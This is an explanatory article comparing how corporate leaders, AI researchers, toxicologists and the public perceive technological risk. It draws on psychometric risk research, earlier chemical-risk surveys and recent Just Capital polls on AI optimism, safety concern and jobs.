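# Why business leaders and researchers perceive AI risk so differently

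## How researchers measure the way people see risk

Risk perception is a person's judgment of how dangerous something is. Psychologists began to measure it in earnest in the 1970s, when many experts could not understand why the public feared nuclear power but seemed unconcerned about road accidents. They have since applied the same methods to vaccines, pesticides, genetically modified food and artificial intelligence. Paul Slovic, one of the founders of the field, wrote in *Perception of risk* (1987) that regulators need to know how other people think about hazards, because well-intended policies may otherwise fail.

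With AI, much of the interest is in how occupations disagree. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that polls Americans on how companies should behave, has found corporate leaders more hopeful about AI than the general public. LEAP, a forecasting panel on AI, surveys both specialists and lay people. Some of the gravest warnings about AI come from researchers who helped build it, and heads of AI companies have issued warnings too, so the divide is not simply between calm insiders and a nervous public.

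An older case of the same kind is *Rating the Risks*, in which Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein compared how several groups ranked the risks of thirty activities and technologies. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, and so did a group of students. Members of the Active Club, a service club of business and professional people, ranked it eighth, and they thought pesticides and spray cans were much safer than the other two groups did. Experts judged nuclear power much less risky than the lay groups did.

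Researchers have offered several explanations for gaps like these, four of which bear on AI: dread, familiarity, perceived control and cultural worldview. Dread and familiarity both come from a single method of measuring how people see risk.

### The psychometric paradigm

In the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards on many scales, and researchers look for the few dimensions behind the ratings. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues established this method in 1978 with *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, a study of League of Women Voters members in Oregon and their husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study almost unchanged with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013.

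Participants first ranked thirty items, from swimming to nuclear power, by the risk of dying from them. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a 20 meant twice the risk. A separate group did the same for benefits. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable at its present level and, if it was too high, how many times safer the activity would have to become. Finally, they rated all the items on nine seven-point scales.

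| Scale (1 to 7) | Bicycles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 1.82 | 5.08 |
| Immediate to delayed effect | 3.14 | 4.39 |
| Known to unknown, for those exposed | 2.22 | 3.59 |
| Known to unknown, for science | 2.29 | 2.47 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 5.42 | 2.19 |
| New to old | 6.42 | 3.73 |
| Kills one at a time to kills many at once | 2.33 | 5.97 |
| Calm to dread | 1.61 | 5.28 |
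| Certainly not fatal to certainly fatal | 3.42 | 5.71 |

Many of these scales overlap. When people rate a hazard as involuntary, they usually also rate it as uncontrollable, so the two ratings carry some of the same information. Factor analysis is a statistical technique that finds such overlap and replaces many correlated scales with a few underlying dimensions, each a weighted mix of the originals. A scale's weight, called its loading, ranges from −1 to 1 and shows how closely the scale follows the dimension.

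Fox-Glassman and Weber found that two dimensions accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, and that a third would have added only 6 per cent. The characteristics that load most strongly on the first dimension, dread, are gut-level dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88) and the power to kill many people at once (0.85). Fatal and involuntary consequences load somewhat less strongly. The second dimension, unknown risk, is the opposite of familiarity. It rises when the people exposed do not know the danger (0.98), when the hazard is new (0.88), when science does not understand it (0.85) and when the harm is delayed (0.83). A hazard's scores on the two dimensions determine its position on a map. Bicycles score low on both dimensions, while nuclear power scores very high on dread.

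A technology's position on the map can change. In 1978 nuclear power was an outlier on both dimensions. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of the thirty hazards on unknown risk, but its scores for dread and catastrophe remained very high. People can therefore get used to a technology and still feel uneasy about it, and the same could happen with AI, which is spreading quickly.

In the 2013 data, dread raised the risk rating, but unknown risk lowered it by about as much, so better-known hazards seemed more dangerous. Early work in the paradigm had suggested that both dimensions raise perceived risk. The list of hazards may explain the difference, since handguns, smoking and police work are all familiar and deadly, and nothing on the list was a new technology in 2013. Even so, anyone who attributes fear of AI to its unfamiliarity cannot assume that unfamiliar hazards generally seem riskier.

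A high risk rating also does not necessarily mean that people want action. In 1978 the items that people thought riskiest tended to be the ones they most wanted made safer, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups of participants. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant correlation. Their participants gave handguns the highest risk score, 77, and on average considered that level of risk roughly acceptable. A survey of how dangerous people think AI is therefore does not show what they want done about it.

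This kind of research first included AI at scale in the Basel Risk Norms, which Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) introduced in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. The norms cover 1,004 sources of risk, including AI. About 1,500 participants rated how risky the items were, and another 2,360 rated them on the nine classic scales. The researchers finished collecting data on October 10, 2022, weeks before the launch of ChatGPT, so the AI ratings are a baseline from before most people had talked to a chatbot.

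The larger set also only partly supports the two-dimensional map, with stronger evidence for dread as a separate dimension than for familiarity. Hussain and colleagues found one strong dimension, close to dread, which correlated at 0.82 with overall riskiness. Their second dimension explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it matched unknown risk poorly, because how new or unknown a hazard was related at least as strongly to the dread-like dimension. The nine scales together still explained about 82 per cent of the differences in average perceived risk between hazards.

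*A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) covers 64 studies, mostly about health, consumer behaviour and finance, and lists familiarity, trust and privacy among the main influences on how people perceive its risks. "Narrow" means systems built for particular tasks, unlike the general-purpose models behind talk of existential risk (human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's control over its future). The reviewers also found no systematic research on how people form these perceptions.

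### Feeling, control and worldview

Ali Alhakami and Slovic reported in 1994 that perceived risk and perceived benefit move in opposite directions, with people who think a technology is very useful tending to think it is safe. If anything, one would expect actual risk and benefit to rise together among technologies in use, since people wouldn't put up with a very dangerous technology unless it was highly beneficial. Alhakami and Slovic traced the inverse relation in people's perceptions to their overall good or bad feeling about the technology.

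In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues tested the idea that people judge a technology's risks and benefits by how they feel about it, which they called the affect heuristic. In one experiment, participants answered under time pressure, which left less room for analysis, and the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger. In another, the researchers gave participants information about only the risk or only the benefit of a technology, and their judgment of the other often changed too. Participants told that the benefit was high, for example, tended to rate the risk as lower.

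The affect heuristic seems to clash with Fox-Glassman and Weber's finding of practically no relation between average risk and average benefit across thirty items. But in their study different people rated risk and benefit, and the researchers told each group to ignore the other quantity. The heuristic concerns how one person's feeling about something shapes both judgments, so a design like theirs could hardly detect it. An executive whose company earns money from AI would feel good about the technology and therefore feel that it is safe. The executive need not calculate the risk or be dishonest. Dread works through the same mechanism, with a bad feeling making a technology seem dangerous.

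Perceived control is the belief that one's own skill or decisions can keep a risk within bounds. The classic scale covers only part of this. Participants rate how far a person exposed to the hazard can avoid death or serious injury "by personal skill or diligence". That works well for a cyclist, but an executive's control over AI lies in deciding whether to buy a system, where to use it and when to switch it off, often while other people bear the consequences.

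Belief in one's own control fits well with people's wider tendency to think they are at less risk than others, which Ann Bostrom describes in *Risk Perceptions* (1997), a review of research on expert and lay judgment. But that doesn't mean control always makes a hazard seem safer. In the 2013 data, controllable hazards scored low on dread, as expected. Yet when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight scales constant, more controllable hazards had *higher* risk ratings. This result may not mean much, because the nine scales overlap and there were only thirty hazards, but it is a reason to test the control explanation rather than assume it.

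A cultural worldview is a general preference about how society should be ordered. The idea comes from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who classified ways of life by how tightly people belong to a group and how much fixed rules and roles govern their lives. The outlook is hierarchical when both are strong, egalitarian when only group ties are strong, individualist when both are weak, and fatalist when rules bind people who belong to no group. Later surveys mostly use two scales, one from hierarchical to egalitarian and the other from individualist to communitarian.

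According to Douglas and her followers, people fear what threatens the social order they prefer. Egalitarians distrust large, closed institutions and worry about the technologies those institutions produce. Hierarchists accept technologies that experts have approved and worry more about crime and disorder. Individualists fear interference with free exchange, such as business regulation.

Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996), in *Integrating sociological and psychological approaches to public perceptions of environmental risks*, tested cultural theory alongside the psychometric scales with 131 residents of Norwich, England, and thirteen hazards. Of the 25 predictions they had drawn from the theory in advance, 18 were correct. For example, egalitarians saw more risk in nuclear power and genetic engineering. But the effects were small, with worldview explaining at most 14 per cent of the differences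 between people in their view of a hazard, compared with up to 50 per cent for the nine psychometric scales.

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has dismissed cultural theory because of figures like these. Marris and colleagues reply that the comparison is unfair. Asking whether people dread a hazard is almost the same as asking whether they think it is risky, so a strong correlation is unsurprising, whereas their worldview questions mentioned neither risk nor technology. Their reply seems right. Worldviews can still be a real, if weak and distant, cause of perceived risk, and they might matter a good deal in a dispute about regulation, but they are unlikely to explain a very large gap between two occupations by themselves.

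The same researchers also tried to find individualists. They recruited 19 people who were starting businesses, through organisations based at the local Chamber of Commerce, and expected them to share a worldview, but they didn't. Many had lost jobs in the recession or had never had one, so they provide little evidence about the boards of large companies. Still, people in business do not necessarily share a worldview, so a researcher who wants to explain executives' attitudes by individualism has to measure how individualistic those executives are.

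### What each explanation predicts for AI

The word "executive" covers people in very different positions. Most run firms that buy and use AI. A few run frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, and some of these leaders began as AI researchers. The groups also overlap, since engineers publish papers, academics consult for industry or work there part-time, and all of them are members of the public. With these caveats, the four explanations lead to the following expectations about how much risk each group should see.

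| If the cause is… | Executives | Engineers | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dread | Low, if AI suggests errors and lawsuits to them | Low for everyday systems, high for those who picture catastrophe | Near their estimate of actual harm, whatever the dread | High, since exposure feels involuntary and the outcome catastrophic |
| Familiarity | Middling, and lower among those who build AI | Lowest | Low in AI, higher in other fields | Highest, but falling with use |
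| Perceived control | Lowest, where they decide how AI is used | Low for faults they can fix, higher for choices their managers make | Higher than executives who know as much | Highest |
| Cultural worldview | Low, if they are individualist or hierarchical | Depends on the person and not the job | High, if they are egalitarian | Divided by worldview |

The entry for academics under dread is based on a finding in *Rating the Risks*. Experts and lay people described the thirty hazards in much the same way, and both called nuclear power catastrophic and dreaded. But lay people's judgments of risk closely followed dread and deadliness, whereas experts' judgments followed the yearly number of deaths and were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. If AI researchers judge risk as those experts did, a frightening scenario should not affect their judgment of the risk unless they also think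 it probable. But they may not be able to judge AI risk that way, because there are no yearly death figures for superintelligence.

All four explanations predict that executives will worry less than the public, so a survey that finds only this gap, however large, cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers can test the explanations with other comparisons. If familiarity is what matters, the people who know AI best should worry least, and a group of specialists who worry more than casual users would be strong evidence against that explanation. Perceived control is best tested by comparing people with similar knowledge but different authority, such as a chief executive and a security chief at the same company. If perceived control matters, an executive who believes that competitors will continue regardless should also worry more than one who feels free to stop, because the first feels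 less in control.

If dread explains the gap between business leaders and researchers, the gap should be wide for catastrophes and narrow for mundane failures such as a wrong invoice. If worldview explains it, the difference between occupations should shrink among people who share a worldview, while egalitarians and individualists in the same occupation should still disagree. Researchers have already tested how worldview relates to perceptions of AI.

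### What the surveys can hide

Most psychometric results are about averages, and Sjöberg, among others, has objected that averages over hazards can hide differences between people. In the Norwich data, the hazards that residents on average called unfair were also, on average, the ones they called unacceptable, with a correlation of 0.78. But when Marris and colleagues compared individuals' views of each hazard, they found this link for only four of the thirteen hazards. Statisticians call it the ecological fallacy to assume that a pattern in group averages also holds for individuals. This matters for AI because the question is why one person worries more than another about the *same* hazard. The high figures for the psychometric scales, including Hussain and colleagues' 82 per cent, mostly measure how well the scales explain why people in general worry more about one hazard than another.

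An average can also hide differences in how people understood the question. In the Norwich focus groups, people interpreted "lack of knowledge" about a risk in at least three ways. Some said that what you don't know doesn't worry you. Others felt that ignorance took away their choice, and many suspected that companies and government were keeping the facts from them. The same people often held all three views. A survey question about familiarity with AI could easily mix these meanings too, so that suspicion of companies is counted together with never having used a chatbot.

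The word "risk" is also unclear. Marris and colleagues asked about it in five ways, including general riskiness, yearly deaths and unacceptability. Of the thirteen hazards, nuclear power ranked first on riskiness and eighth on deaths. General riskiness correlated at 0.69 with unacceptability and at only 0.33 with deaths, so people asked simply about "risk" seem to think more about what they are willing to tolerate than about how many people die. Surveys of AI vary at least as much. One may ask whether AI will be good for society, and another may ask for the probability of human extinction. If executives answer the first question and researchers answer the second, the gap between them might be due as much to the questions as to differences between the groups.

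In 2001, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the nine empirical studies comparing experts with lay people and found little good evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. The early studies had methodological weaknesses, and in the later ones the experts often differed from the public in age, sex or education, any of which might have produced the gap. In the Norwich survey, women generally rated risks higher than men did, while people with university degrees and, on most measures, people with higher incomes rated them lower. No single characteristic explained more than about 10 per cent of the variation in general risk perception. But executives and AI engineers are disproportionately well-paid men with degrees, and all three traits were associated with lower ratings. It would help to compare executives with other well-paid, educated men before explaining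 their lower concern in terms of dread or control.

Experts also disagree among themselves. Bostrom cites work by Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith, who found that life scientists saw more risk in nuclear power and radioactive waste than other scientists did, and that university scientists saw more than scientists who worked as business consultants. Researchers use the term "affiliation effect" for differences like the second, between experts in the same field who have different kinds of employer. Simple ignorance on one side cannot explain such a difference, but the difference doesn't show that employers changed anyone's mind, since people may choose employers who suit their views.

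Researchers have to survey several elites at once to separate the effects of knowledge from those of employment and politics. For *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues (1991) surveyed scientists, environmental campaigners, business association members, state legislators and ordinary households in Colorado and New Mexico. However, the elites answered by post and the households by telephone, and people do not always give an interviewer the answer they would write on a form.

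## An earlier comparison: chemical company managers, toxicologists and the public

In a series of studies starting in 1988, Slovic and various colleagues asked toxicologists in three countries how dangerous they thought chemicals were. They asked the American and Canadian public many of the same questions, and finally the senior managers of a British chemical company. Toxicologists work for companies, governments and universities, so we can also use the surveys to compare people with similar training but different employers.

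### Who answered, and what they rated

Kraus, Malmfors and Slovic (1992) began the series in the United States with *Intuitive Toxicology*, which compared lay people's assumptions about poisons with those of specialists. They spent almost a year writing questions that were neither too technical for the public nor too crude for experts, according to a shorter paper of the same title by Nancy Neil (Kraus's later name), Malmfors and Slovic. The team then gave the same questionnaire to 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology and 262 residents of Portland, Oregon.

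*Intuitive Toxicology II* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1995) repeated much of this in Canada, where 150 toxicologists answered by post and a polling firm interviewed 1,506 adults by telephone. *Evaluating Chemical Risks* (Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, 1996) reports a survey sent to all 857 members of the British Toxicology Society in January 1994, to which 312 replied. *Judgments of Chemical Risks* (Mertz, Slovic and Purchase, 1998) surveyed 19 senior managers of a major chemical company in the United Kingdom.

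The British toxicologists rated 29 hazards, including asbestos, food additives, pesticides in food, nuclear power, alcohol, suntanning and crime. They judged the health risk each one posed to the average exposed citizen as almost none (1), slight (2), moderate (3) or high (4). A person's risk-perception index is the average of the 29 ratings. About 80 per cent of the British toxicologists scored between 1.5 and 2.5, and only 2.9 per cent scored above 3. The Canadian survey listed 38 items and asked instead about the risk to Canadians as a whole. In that survey, 72 per cent of toxicologists scored between 1.5 and 2.5, and just under 5 per cent scored above 3.

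Because the list of hazards is so mixed, the index measures a general tendency to see danger as much as an opinion about chemicals. Canadian toxicologists who saw more risk in one hazard usually saw more in the others. Of the 703 pairs of hazards, 96 per cent correlated positively, and even the ratings of nuclear power and street drugs correlated at 0.32. Some of this correlation may only reflect a habit of choosing higher or lower ratings.

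The managers judged the risks of most chemicals to be quite small. Mertz and colleagues found that the managers saw less risk than British toxicologists did, and far less than the Canadian public. Their views were similar to those of British toxicologists in industry and government, but unlike those of toxicologists in universities.

This comparison mixes British and Canadian samples. British toxicologists saw less risk in most hazards than Canadian toxicologists did. If the British public also sees less risk than the Canadian public, part of the gap between the managers and the public comes from the difference between the countries. That difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because experts and the public also differed widely within Canada. Members of the public there were more likely than toxicologists to call a hazard a high risk for 36 of the 38 items.

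Nineteen managers is also a very small sample. If their scores varied about as much as the Canadian toxicologists' scores, which had a standard deviation of roughly 0.4, the managers' average would have a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way. That is precise enough to detect a large gap with the public, but not to establish that managers and industry toxicologists think alike, since a moderate difference between them could easily have gone unnoticed.

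### Doses and animal tests

Part of the public's concern came from a different idea of how poisons work. Toxicologists learn that any substance is harmful in a large enough dose, and that a small enough dose of most substances does little. Neil and colleagues found that lay people tended to see chemicals as either safe or dangerous, and to think that even a small exposure to a carcinogen was almost certain to cause harm. Fewer than half of the Portland respondents, and fewer than a quarter of a national sample, rejected the idea that a person exposed to a carcinogen will probably get cancer some day, compared with 91 per cent of the British toxicologists.

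The researchers liken the lay view to contagion, in which contact is enough to contaminate. The public did recognise that dose matters for prescription drugs, which they also regarded fairly favourably despite the harm they can do. The experts had some sense of contagion too. Of the British toxicologists, 27.5 per cent would not drink their tap water if it contained a carcinogen at levels below regulatory concern.

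So the gap between toxicologists and the public was partly a disagreement about facts, and the toxicologists were right about them. The managers' ratings are harder to explain by differences in knowledge. Managers saw less risk than the toxicologists, who presumably knew more about poisons. If knowledge alone made people see less risk, the toxicologists should have had the lowest ratings. Familiarity from working around chemicals every day might still have lowered the managers' ratings.

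Toxicologists were much less united about the animal tests their profession relies on. In Britain, 48 per cent agreed that an animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's, and 49 per cent disagreed. Only 35 per cent agreed that if a study found evidence that a chemical causes cancer in animals, the chemical could be expected to cause cancer in humans. In the United States, 41 per cent agreed with this second statement and 58 per cent disagreed, according to *Advancing the One Health Framework in EU Plant Protection Product Regulation*, a review of pesticide rules.

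The public trusted animal tests more when they found cancer. In Canada, the share of the public who trusted the tests rose from 60 per cent in general to 82 per cent when they found cancer, while the share of toxicologists fell from 66 to 51 per cent. Slovic and colleagues conclude in the British paper that animal studies are effective at frightening the public but don't give scientists evidence they find convincing. Two-thirds of the British toxicologists still thought that experts could estimate the health risks of chemicals with reasonable accuracy, an inconsistency the researchers could not explain.

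### Differences between employers

Answers to the question about positive animal tests also differed by affiliation. The table gives the percentage of toxicologists in each country who agreed that a chemical that causes cancer in animals can reasonably be expected to cause it in humans.

| Survey | Industry | Government | Universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0 | 52.7 | 48.9 |
| Canada | 42.1 | 56.4 | 58.3 |
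| Britain | 29.7 | 35.2 | 39.3 |

Industry toxicologists were the most sceptical in all three countries, but the gap varies a good deal. In Britain, the gap between industry and universities is under ten points, which could be chance with about 116 respondents from industry and 82 from universities. This hardly supports the claim by Slovic and colleagues that British toxicologists in industry were "much more likely" than others to disagree with the statement. The American gap of 27 points is harder to dismiss as chance.

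In Britain the effect is clearer in the ratings of the 29 hazards. University toxicologists gave the highest ratings for most of them. They were over 15 percentage points more likely than industry toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in six hazards: prescription drugs, non-prescription drugs, chemical pollution in the workplace, alcohol, suntanning and nuclear reactors. Industry toxicologists were never more worried about a hazard than another group by a margin that large.

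### What might cause the affiliation effect

Slovic and colleagues did not draw a conclusion about the causes, because toxicologists with different employers also differed in sex, experience and daily work. The study's figures still fit some explanations better than others.

Financial incentives are the obvious possible explanation. A chemical company gains when regulators trust an animal test that finds nothing, and loses when they act on one that finds cancer. Industry toxicologists' confidence in the tests followed this pattern. In Britain, 52 per cent of them accepted animal tests as a reliable guide in general, but only 30 per cent accepted a positive result for cancer. Among university toxicologists the figures were nearly equal, at 37 and 39 per cent.

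There are legitimate reasons to discount animal evidence, though. Laboratories give animals far higher doses than people normally encounter, and 85.5 per cent of the British toxicologists thought that carcinogenicity studies overestimate human risk partly because some effects occur only at high doses. In Canada, Slovic and colleagues found that when a test found cancer, confidence fell from 72 to 58 per cent among university toxicologists and from 68 to 42 per cent among industry toxicologists. An incentive is needed to explain only the extra fall in industry, which might instead come from industry toxicologists' greater experience of product testing.

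The list of hazards suggests that incentives are only part of the explanation. Toxicologists defending their employer's products would play down the risks of drugs and workplace chemicals, as the British ones in industry may have done. But a drug or chemical company gains little if its staff are relaxed about suntanning, alcohol or nuclear reactors. Self-selection explains those ratings more easily, since people who worry less about risk in general may be more willing to work in industry. None of the surveys followed toxicologists from before their first job, so they cannot show which attitudes toxicologists brought with them and which they acquired at work.

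One measurable form of selection, by sex, can explain only a small part of the effect. Women were more likely than men to see a moderate or high risk in 27 of the 29 hazards, and they made up 38 per cent of the university toxicologists but only 23 per cent of those in industry. Even if women were 25 percentage points more likely than men to rate a hazard as moderate or high, this difference in their share would produce a gap of only about four points between universities and industry. Men and women also did not differ on chemical pollution in the workplace, one of the hazards on which toxicologists' ratings varied most by employer.

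Another possible explanation is daily experience of safeguards, which can be tested by looking at toxicologists in government. They have no products to sell, so if profit were the whole explanation, they should agree with university toxicologists. They did agree about positive animal tests in the United States and Canada. But in Britain they were over 15 percentage points less likely than university toxicologists to see a moderate or high risk in nuclear reactors, nuclear waste, outdoor air pollution and pesticides in food, all of which governments regulate. Toxicologists in both industry and government seem to have been least worried about several of the hazards that their own employers were supposed to control.

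That would fit perceived control, and it would also explain why the managers resembled government toxicologists as well as those in industry. Similarly, *The Differences in Risk Perception between Practitioners in the Non-Coal-Mining Industry* cites a finding that experts rated the risk of a radiation leak higher than nuclear plant employees did. People who see the safeguards working may have good grounds for confidence. They may also have a non-financial incentive to believe that their own work succeeds. The pattern in the British data rests on only about 53 government toxicologists, and nobody predicted it, so it is best treated as a lead for further research.

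Finally, toxicologists with different employers may have seen different evidence, which probably explains some of their disagreement. Those in industry did more testing, those in government more risk assessment and those in universities more research. But toxicologists still disagreed when Slovic and his colleagues asked them to judge identical evidence.

### The same data, read differently

The Canadian and British questionnaires both summarised a two-year study of bromoethane, an industrial chemical they called only "Chemical B", by the National Toxicology Program, a US government testing programme. Male and female rats and mice breathed air containing 0, 100, 200 or 400 parts per million of the chemical. The toxicologists had to rate the strength of the evidence of cancer for each sex of each species, using the programme's categories.

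The British toxicologists came closest to agreement on the female mice. Uterine tumours appeared in none of the 50 unexposed animals, 4 of 50 at the lowest dose, 5 of 47 at the middle dose and 27 of 48 at the highest. The programme's expert panel called this clear evidence, as did 70.5 per cent of the toxicologists. Among the male mice, lung tumours appeared in 7 of 50 unexposed animals, then in 6, 12 and 15 as the dose rose. The panel thought this equivocal, as did only 28 per cent of the toxicologists. Another 64 per cent saw some or clear evidence. Only eight of the 312 toxicologists matched the panel on all four groups of animals.

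In Canada, Slovic and colleagues found four characteristics that went with toxicologists seeing stronger evidence of cancer in these tests: being a woman, seeing a high risk in a second chemical, seeing a high risk in nuclear power, and *disagreeing* that people in authority tend to abuse their power. Nuclear power has no bearing on tumours in rats, so a general attitude to danger seems to have influenced how specialists read technical data. However, the four together accounted for only about 16 per cent of the differences between toxicologists, and the researchers had picked them from a long list, which makes some chance findings likely.

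Canadian toxicologists who thought that people in authority abuse their power tended to see more danger on the broader risk-perception index (a correlation of 0.25), but they also tended to draw weaker conclusions from the cancer data. It is hard to see how cultural theory would predict both.

The British correlations are weaker still. Toxicologists with a higher index were slightly more likely to judge bromoethane a probable human carcinogen, but the correlation was only 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in their judgements. The correlation between years of experimental work and seeing evidence of cancer in the four tests was somewhat stronger, at 0.19.

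Worldview also correlated modestly with the index. In Britain, the correlation was 0.27 for distrust of authority, 0.18 for a fatalistic sense of having little control over one's health, and 0.12 for egalitarianism. If individualism makes business people calm about risk, individualist toxicologists should have had lower scores. But in Britain, those who agreed that people with more ability should earn more had slightly higher scores (a correlation of 0.14). In Canada the correlation was negative (−0.12) but not statistically significant. One or two statements are a poor measure of worldview, so these surveys cannot rule out the explanation, but they give it little support as the main reason toxicologists differed.

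Slovic drew the wider lesson that scientific training does not remove judgment from risk assessment. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999) he argues that "danger is real, but risk is socially constructed", meaning that every assessment combines science with psychological, social and political influences. The bromoethane results support a moderate version of this view, since judgment mattered most where the tumour counts were ambiguous and less where they rose steeply with the dose.

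### How far the comparison extends to AI

A sample of nineteen managers from one firm cannot show how business leaders in general see risk, but a later survey about another technology found much the same order in how groups perceived risk. In *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders*, Capon, Gillespie and colleagues (2015) asked Australians whether manufactured nanomaterials (extremely small engineered particles) were a risk to their health. Of the public, 65.7 per cent agreed, compared with 26.7 per cent of academics in the field, 21.1 per cent of government respondents and 5.0 per cent of people in nanotechnology businesses. Only 21 people from business took part, and the 5.0 per cent represents one person, but the difference between business and academics was still statistically significant.

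Capon and colleagues also found that members of the public who knew more about nanotechnology saw less risk in it, as the familiarity explanation predicts. But even those who knew the most were more worried than the academics, government officials and business people. Most of the academics were developing or studying the technology itself, and only about 2 per cent worked on toxicity, ethics or public attitudes. This makes them a closer parallel to AI researchers than toxicologists are.

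These cases make it reasonable to expect that people who make a technology will see less risk in it than academics do, and that academics will see less than the public does. They also give surveys a good reason to record where AI researchers work, because the average for "experts" could shift simply because a survey reached more people in companies.

The managers are a poor guide to most corporate leaders, however, because their company made the chemicals, whereas most executives run firms that only buy and use AI. The managers' nearest counterparts are the heads of frontier AI companies, some of whom have publicly warned that their own technology could be catastrophic, which the chemical surveys would not lead one to expect.

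This history also does not show that the calmer side is usually right. The public did misunderstand doses, but toxicologists did not simply endorse the industry's view either. STATS's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009) surveyed 937 members of the US Society of Toxicology on how accurately various organisations describe chemical risks. Of those who gave an opinion, 57 per cent thought that the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, understated the risks, and 96 per cent thought that Greenpeace overstated them.

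Toxicologists could make such judgments because they had tumour counts, measured doses and records of human exposure. No experiment on AI catastrophe is equivalent to the one with four groups of mice, where harm rose with each measured dose. Researchers can test AI models under artificial conditions, but they must then judge how far the results apply outside the laboratory, and they have no past catastrophes to check that judgment against. The risks also differ, because the risk-perception index dealt with health risks to an average exposed citizen, which are more like everyday AI failures, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot, than like human extinction.

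## Corporate leaders, investors and the American public

Just Capital has surveyed corporate leaders, investors and the American public about AI several times since the fall of 2025. In January 2026, 90 per cent of corporate leaders expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years, compared with 66 per cent of the public. The two groups were much closer on safety, with 52 per cent of leaders and 47 per cent of the public highly concerned.

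### Who answered

Just Capital published the first results in *American Public, Investor, and Executive Perspectives on Responsible AI Deployment* (2025). It published the January results in *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) and the April results in *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026).

| | Fall 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
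|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate leaders | 111 | 103 | 105 |
| Investors | 98 | 100 | 101 |
| Public | 2,052 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of adults who qualified | All | 72% | 80% |

The corporate leaders were recruited through Gerson Lehrman Group, which connects clients with expert consultants. They worked at organisations with at least 500 employees and had a say in how those organisations used AI. Most were top executives, such as chief executives and finance chiefs. The sample had only about a hundred people, so even with random sampling, a difference of less than about ten points between leaders and the public could easily be due to chance. The sample also wasn't random, and executives who offer their expertise for hire may be keener on AI than others.

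The public sample changed after the first wave. In the fall of 2025, the Harris Poll surveyed adults in general. From January it accepted only people who used AI or had some interest in using or learning about it, which excluded about 28 per cent of adults. Even so, 34 per cent of the narrower sample described themselves as sceptical about AI and its daily uses, though this was probably a smaller share than in the country as a whole. Just Capital warns against reading the changes between the first two waves as precise trends.

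The screening could account for the whole rise in public optimism from 58 per cent in the fall to 66 per cent in January. If 37 per cent of the excluded adults thought AI would be a net positive, the figure for all adults was still 58 per cent, and the gap with corporate leaders was 32 points rather than 24. The rise to 70 per cent in April is harder to explain this way, because the poll excluded only 20 per cent of adults that time. Only one in ten of those excluded could have been optimistic if the figure for all adults had stayed at 58 per cent.

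The investor sample in the first wave consisted of 98 people who had registered for a conference run by the Robin Hood Foundation, a charity, and only 56 of them were institutional investors. For the later waves, Just Capital recruited investment professionals through NewtonX, a market research company. Investor optimism rose from 80 to 94 per cent between the first two waves, perhaps only because the sample changed. The drop to 76 per cent in April is better evidence of a real change, since NewtonX supplied the samples both before and after it.

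### Hope and concern

Each group answered separate questions about AI's overall effect and about particular concerns. The table shows what percentage of each group expected a net positive effect and what percentage was highly concerned (the top three points on a ten-point scale).

| | Corporate leaders | Investors | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net positive, fall 2025 | 93 | 80 | 58 |
| Net positive, January 2026 | 90 | 94 | 66 |
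| Net positive, April 2026 | 90 | 76 | 70 |
| Concerned about safety and security, fall 2025 | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Concerned about safety and security, January 2026 | 52 | 50 | 47 |
| Concerned about social stability, fall 2025 | 41 | 58 | 48 |
| Concerned about social stability, January 2026 | 35 | 38 | 43 |

In the first wave, leaders and the public were 35 points apart on whether AI would be a net positive, but only 7 points apart on safety and security, with the public more concerned. In January, leaders were more concerned, by 5 points. Both safety differences could be due to chance, so these surveys can't show which group worries more about safety. They do show that any difference in concern about safety is much smaller than the difference over whether AI will be a net positive.

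The two questions also measure different things. People had to choose between positive and negative when asked about the net effect, so someone who thought the benefits would barely outweigh the harm counted the same as an enthusiast. The safety question covered accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, and people didn't have to weigh these against benefits. An executive could be very worried about misuse and still think AI would do more good than harm.

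### Jobs

Corporate leaders were more pessimistic than the public about unemployment. In January, 72 per cent of leaders and 75 per cent of investors thought AI would worsen unemployment, compared with 57 per cent of the public. The results were almost the same in the first wave. In January, 55 per cent of leaders also expected environmental damage, compared with 33 per cent of the public, although the two groups had been level a few months earlier.

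But when Just Capital asked for the single most likely effect on the workforce over the next two to three years, only 13 per cent of leaders and 10 per cent of investors chose large-scale job losses, compared with 30 per cent of the public. Most leaders (55 per cent) and investors (68 per cent) expected fewer entry-level positions and higher skill requirements for the remaining jobs. Only 30 per cent of the public chose this answer.

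By April, 22 per cent of leaders and 20 per cent of investors expected large-scale job losses, while the public's share had not changed. Either increase could be due to chance in samples of this size, but a rise in both groups is stronger evidence of a real change. The share of leaders reporting significant job cuts at their own organisations also rose, from 9 per cent in January to 19 per cent in April.

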